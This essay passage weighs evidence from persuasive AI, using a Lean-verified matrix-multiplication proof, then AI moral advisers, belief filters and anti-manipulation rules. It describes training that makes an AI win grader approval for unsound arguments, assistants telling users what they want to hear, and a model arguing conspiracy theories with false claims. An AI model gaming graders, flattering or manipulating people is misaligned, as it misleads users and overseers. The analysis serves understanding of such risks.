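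Between 1990 and August 2026 the record fell by only about 0.005, but many researchers still thought the true answer was 2, which IFLScience described as the view of most experts. Their reasons were partly aesthetic. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," the computer scientist Chris Umans told Quanta Magazine, admitting that he found it hard to tell scientific thinking from wishful thinking. Strassen disagreed, and when a colleague asked him whether 2 was achievable, he said "no" five times.

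The computer scientist Scott Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence in 2. He doubted them because he saw no strong argument on either side, as he recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). So their prior was confident but poorly supported, and a discounting rule protects such a prior as firmly as a well-supported one.

OpenAI's October result was consistent with the expectation, since 2.25 is closer to 2 than the old record was, but the November result contradicted it by proving that no method can beat 2.25. Bill Gasarch, who co-writes the Computational Complexity blog, had thought 2.25 was a pretty enough number to be the final answer, and planned to believe it was if nobody improved on it for a few weeks. In the blog's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), he admits it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

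### Checking the work

Other researchers re-proved the October result within weeks. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended it from the complex numbers to every field (a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division). They also showed that the ingredients of OpenAI's proof couldn't give a better exponent, but left open whether another method could. OpenAI's proof showed that fast algorithms exist but didn't construct one. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, did construct one, though it is far too slow for matrices of any realistic size.

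Part of Pass's argument needs only school algebra. Suppose you want to multiply a polynomial *A* by four others, *P*₁ to *P*₄, where each polynomial has the form *x* + *yz* for some numbers *x* and *y*. You would normally do four multiplications. Instead, multiply *A* by three differences:

*P*₁ − *zP*₂,  *P*₂ − *zP*₃,  *P*₃ − *zP*₄.

Adding the first result, *z* times the second and *z*² times the third cancels the middle terms and leaves *AP*₁ − *z*³*AP*₄. *AP*₁ contains no power of *z* above *z*², and *z*³*AP*₄ contains none below *z*³, so you can read both products off the sum. The other two products then follow from the differences, which gives four products from three multiplications.

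This doesn't save any work yet, because the differences are longer than the original polynomials. But with more polynomials, a gap opens between the two products that remain, and Pass uses it to fit in part of another product. With *c* multiplications in place of three, repeating the trick in many variables gives any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*).

For *c* = 10 this is 2.367, already below the record that stood in August. For *c* = 100 it is 2.261, and as *c* grows it approaches 2.25.

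The November proof is much harder to follow and runs to 111 pages. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines it. If some method beat an exponent of 2.25, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The repeated shrinking would take these networks below the minimum size set by a separate theorem, so no such method exists.

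Few people could find an error in an argument that long, but they don't have to, because OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a program that checks every step against fixed rules of logic. The formal theorem is that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field for methods that only add, subtract and multiply. The paper also allows division, which Strassen showed in 1973 makes no difference to the exponent over infinite fields. The Lean proof doesn't cover the paper's exact minimum for each size of matrix, about *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions.

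An outside group rebuilt the 257,771-line formal proof and ran it through two separate checking programs, which both accepted it (Go Check Yourself, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). The proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and left no steps unproved.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on its author

Suppose a researcher was 90% sure that the exponent was 2. Lean accepts every correct formal proof, but suppose it would also let a false result through one time in 10,000, because of a bug or because the formal statement didn't mean what people thought. The likelihood ratio is then 10,000, and her confidence in 2 should fall from 90% to about 0.1%. If she cut the ratio to a tenth because the proof contradicted her, her confidence would still fall to about 1%. She could keep her false belief only by ignoring the proof altogether.

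If she had only the 111 pages, she could reasonably stay near 90%, because an AI might have written an equally impressive paper for the opposite conclusion. The Lean check gives her a reason to move from that estimate, because Lean applies the same rules however well the paper reads.

A proof also protects against a persuader who tells the truth selectively, because no omitted fact could make a proved theorem false. So she doesn't need to ask why OpenAI chose this theorem, or what it would have published if the answer had been 2.

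She does need to ask what the theorem means. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted in October that 42% of the results OpenAI had just released came with complete Lean proofs, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A manipulator could prove one thing and describe it as another. For matrix multiplication, the statement is short, and Maier found it readable, so checking it takes far less work than checking the proof. The statement concerns arithmetic operations, and Computational Complexity points out that the corresponding question about circuits that work on individual bits is still open, so it would be misleading to tell the public that AI had settled every version of the question.

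After seeing several such proofs hold up, Aaronson now assumes that any proof published by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. That is reasonable for mathematics, where the companies have a record that others can check. It would be a mistake to trust an AI's views on ethics in the same way, because an AI can be right about every theorem and still be wrong about how people should live.

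### A well-meaning AI with a mistaken philosophy

Suppose an aligned AI adviser tells a mother that she owes strangers' children as much as her own, and she can't find a flaw in its argument. The AI may still be wrong, and she can't find out by running an experiment or using a proof checker. If the AI is superhumanly persuasive and billions of people consult it, nearly everyone could come to share its mistake, and they might act on it in ways that later generations couldn't undo.

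Ordinary training could produce such an adviser even if neither the AI nor its developers tried to deceive anyone, because it rewards whatever the graders approve of. Suppose philosophers grade an AI's arguments, and at first approve of 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. Their approval is then evidence that an argument is sound, with a likelihood ratio of 2. After long training, they might approve of 95% of its sound arguments and 90% of its unsound ones. The AI's grades have gone up, but the likelihood ratio has fallen to about 1.06.

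A developer could try to correct this by training the AI on questions with known answers and penalizing it whenever it wins approval for a wrong answer. The developer would hope that the AI learns to be persuasive only when it is right. But it might learn this only for questions like those in training, and ethics has few questions with known answers.

Formal proof helps less with moral questions. Suppose an AI proves that three attractive principles about happiness together imply that an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a small population of very happy people. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows, but not that the principles are true. If the mother is 95% sure that the conclusion is false, she can't consistently give more than a 5% chance to all three principles being true. She has to give up at least one principle or change her mind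 about the conclusion, and she can't use the proof to decide which.

In mathematics people almost always accept the conclusion, because they are surer of the axioms than of any guess about the exponent. In ethics it is often sensible to reject a premise instead, and this isn't discounting as long as she counts her doubt about the conclusion only once. But a persuader could exploit this step by making the principles sound much more certain than they are.

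The computer scientist Wei Dai thinks the underlying problem is that we lack a method for judging philosophical arguments. Mathematicians agree, for practical purposes, on what counts as a proof, but philosophers have no comparable agreement about what counts as good reasoning. If people had a sound theory of philosophical reasoning, an AI could use it to catch errors in their thinking and protect them from manipulative arguments. Dai has therefore argued for pausing AI development, probably for decades, until people understand philosophical reasoning better.

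One objection is that many people would reject any proposed method that overturned beliefs they cared about, as a believer would on learning that the method counted against God. Dai answers that people might find a method attractive before anyone had worked out its consequences. A deeper objection is that no such method may exist. Mathematics offers some encouragement, because mathematicians successfully check one another's proofs without having settled what numbers are. But they can do that because they accept nearly the same starting points, and people arguing about ethics often don't.

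Discounting would protect the mother if the AI's philosophy were mistaken. It would also have protected a slaveholder in 1780 from the arguments for abolition, which he too might have been unable to answer. People usually think that many moral certainties of earlier centuries were wrong, and they have little reason to think their own are the first to be entirely right.

### Letting an AI guard one's beliefs

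A person could resist a persuasive AI by having her own AI screen what she reads and remove or rebut whatever challenges her beliefs. For example, devout Christian parents in the year 3000 might teach their children at home with an AI tutor that teaches chemistry and history very well and has a skilful reply to every argument against the family's faith. Today a community that shuts out the wider world usually ends up with fewer jobs and worse schools, but good enough AI might remove almost all of these disadvantages.

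The parents can defend this with arguments that don't depend on their religion. If outside persuaders can argue convincingly for anything, their arguments are weak evidence, so the family loses little by not hearing them. A debate between such a persuader and an unaided person isn't fair, and it seems odd to insist that she face it without help. Everyone already relies on editors, teachers and spam filters to decide what reaches them. And people are entitled to spend their lives practicing their faith instead of constantly defending it against something cleverer than they are.

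Banning such filters could also be more dangerous than allowing them. Someone would have to decide which beliefs people must hear challenged and which challenges were fair. A government with the power to make people listen to arguments against their religion could use the same power against its critics.

Holdouts may even benefit everyone else. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most trusted AI has a mistaken moral philosophy. If it does and everyone listens to it, everyone adopts the mistake and nobody is left to point it out. A few communities that never listened would preserve other ideas. This is a good argument for having some closed-minded people, though it doesn't show that any particular one is right.

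The first argument against such filters is that children don't choose them. An adult who converts and then asks an AI to protect her faith has at least heard the alternatives, but a child who has never heard them can't consent to missing them. Filters could also make false beliefs last much longer. Suppose 5% of a community's children in each generation come to reject some false belief. After forty generations, or about a thousand years, only 13% of the community's descendants would still hold it. If a filter cut the rejection rate to 0.1%, 96% would still hold it.

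The filter would also be a persuader in a strong position, since it would choose what the family saw every day and could remove criticism of itself along with criticism of the faith. If whoever controlled it wanted to change the family's politics, the family would struggle to notice, because they would no longer hear from rival persuaders who could contradict it.

Competition between AIs might not solve this. Imagine a society in which left-wing, right-wing and religious users each have their own assistant, and one unpopular assistant is more accurate than the rest. At first it wins money by betting against the others, but they learn to copy its forecasts about elections and harvests, where mistakes soon become obvious. They keep telling users what they want to hear about God, justice and history, and teach them to distrust the accurate assistant. Companies compete hardest for people who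 haven't yet chosen an assistant, and eventually most people have one they will never leave. Each assistant seems reliable about everything because it is reliable about things like the weather. This is speculation, but it shows how beliefs could become locked in even if every AI did what its users wanted.

Adults should probably be free to use such filters, partly because the power to forbid them would be easy to abuse. The argument is much weaker for children, who need some contact with outsiders if they are ever to choose for themselves. A filter that blocks invented evidence and emotional pressure, whichever side they come from, protects a person's judgement, while one that blocks conclusions protects only her current opinions. She can more easily tell which kind she has if the filter keeps a list of what it removed and lets her, or a friend who disagrees with her, look through it.

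### Waiting, checking and acting

Waiting before acting is the simplest of the gentler alternatives to ignoring contrary arguments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of AI's effect on people's opinions had faded when they answered again months later, so someone who waited would often have found that she no longer wanted to act. Waiting also does little harm when the AI is right. Outsiders re-proved the October matrix result in about three weeks and rebuilt the November one in eleven days, so a researcher could have waited a month for confirmation instead of ignoring the proofs and staying wrong indefinitely.

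Waiting helps only if something useful happens in the meantime. A lab result on the tap water may arrive within a month, but a decisive answer about what the mother owes to strangers probably won't. She should also spend part of that time away from the AI, because its effect on her may not fade if they talk every day.

Independent checking is stronger, but the checker's mistakes need to have different causes from those of the AI being checked. If one AI misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time, and a second misses it equally often but for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 4% of the time. If they learned from the same graders and have the same blind spot, the figure may be close to 20%, and the second opinion will raise our confidence without catching many more flaws. Having two AIs debate each other is a partial check for the same reason, since it can expose a fact that one side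 left out but not a mistake that both sides share. For a moral question, it may be worth asking people from a different tradition, because they at least make different mistakes.

The mother can also ask the AI to divide its argument into steps and say how she could check each one. It might claim that a donation of a certain size would save a child's life, that distance makes no moral difference, and that she should therefore sell her house. She can check the first claim by looking up studies of the charity. The second is a moral principle, which she can't check that way and has to think through. The third doesn't follow without further assumptions about what she owes her family. She may accept the first, give the second some weight and reject the third. This lets her judge each step separately instead of accepting or refusing the whole argument, although a manipulator could still choose which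 checkable facts to include.

She can change her mind because of an argument and still wait before making major changes to her life. Suppose she ends up 60% convinced, and thinks that selling the house would do 100 units of good if the AI is right and 200 units of harm if it is wrong. The expected result is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so she shouldn't sell until she is at least two-thirds sure. But at 60% she might well start giving a tenth of her income, which she can stop doing if she changes her mind.

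This policy depends on how sure she feels, which is a weakness against a superhuman persuader. If the AI can raise her confidence to 60%, it can perhaps raise it to 99%, and the policy would then fail. A better rule depends on something outside the conversation. For example, she could decide not to sell property or send a large sum because of an AI's argument until a month has passed and two friends who haven't talked to that AI agree. Many organizations already require two signatures on large payments so that a second person judges each payment independently.

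Such rules also do less harm than discounting when the AI is honest, because the mother can still let the argument change her mind, discuss it, and look for further evidence. Persuaders often set short deadlines because a delay that only slows a good adviser may lose a con man the sale.

But inaction can be irreversible too. A family that waits a year to deal with lead in the water can't undo the harm to a child, and enslaved people suffered for every year that slaveholders spent considering whether to free them. The stricter standard should therefore apply to whichever choice would be harder to reverse, even when that choice is to do nothing. Often there is a cheap temporary measure, such as drinking bottled water until the test comes back.

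### Promises not to manipulate

Developers have published rules against manipulation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows the model to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and forbids it to exploit psychological weaknesses. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model to steer users toward an agenda of its own. They count concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering, so the rule covers persuaders who mislead without lying.

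A listener who can't verify such a promise should give it little weight by itself, because a dishonest company would make it too. Suppose 95% of honest developers and 80% of dishonest ones would publish such rules. If she starts out 50% confident that a developer is honest, reading its rules should raise her confidence only to about 54%. The promise does give journalists, researchers and employees something definite to hold the company to, and being caught breaking it would be embarrassing. The promise deserves more weight if outsiders regularly test the models and publish what they find.

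The rules also describe how developers want their models to behave, and the models don't always behave that way. When Costello and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to argue for conspiracy theories, it did so very effectively, often with false claims. A user who had read only Anthropic's rules would not have expected that.

These rules restrict how an AI may persuade the mother, but an AI that follows them perfectly and argues honestly can still be mistaken. If it has the wrong moral philosophy, it can explain its reasoning openly, answer all her questions, disclose every method it uses, and still talk her into selling the house.
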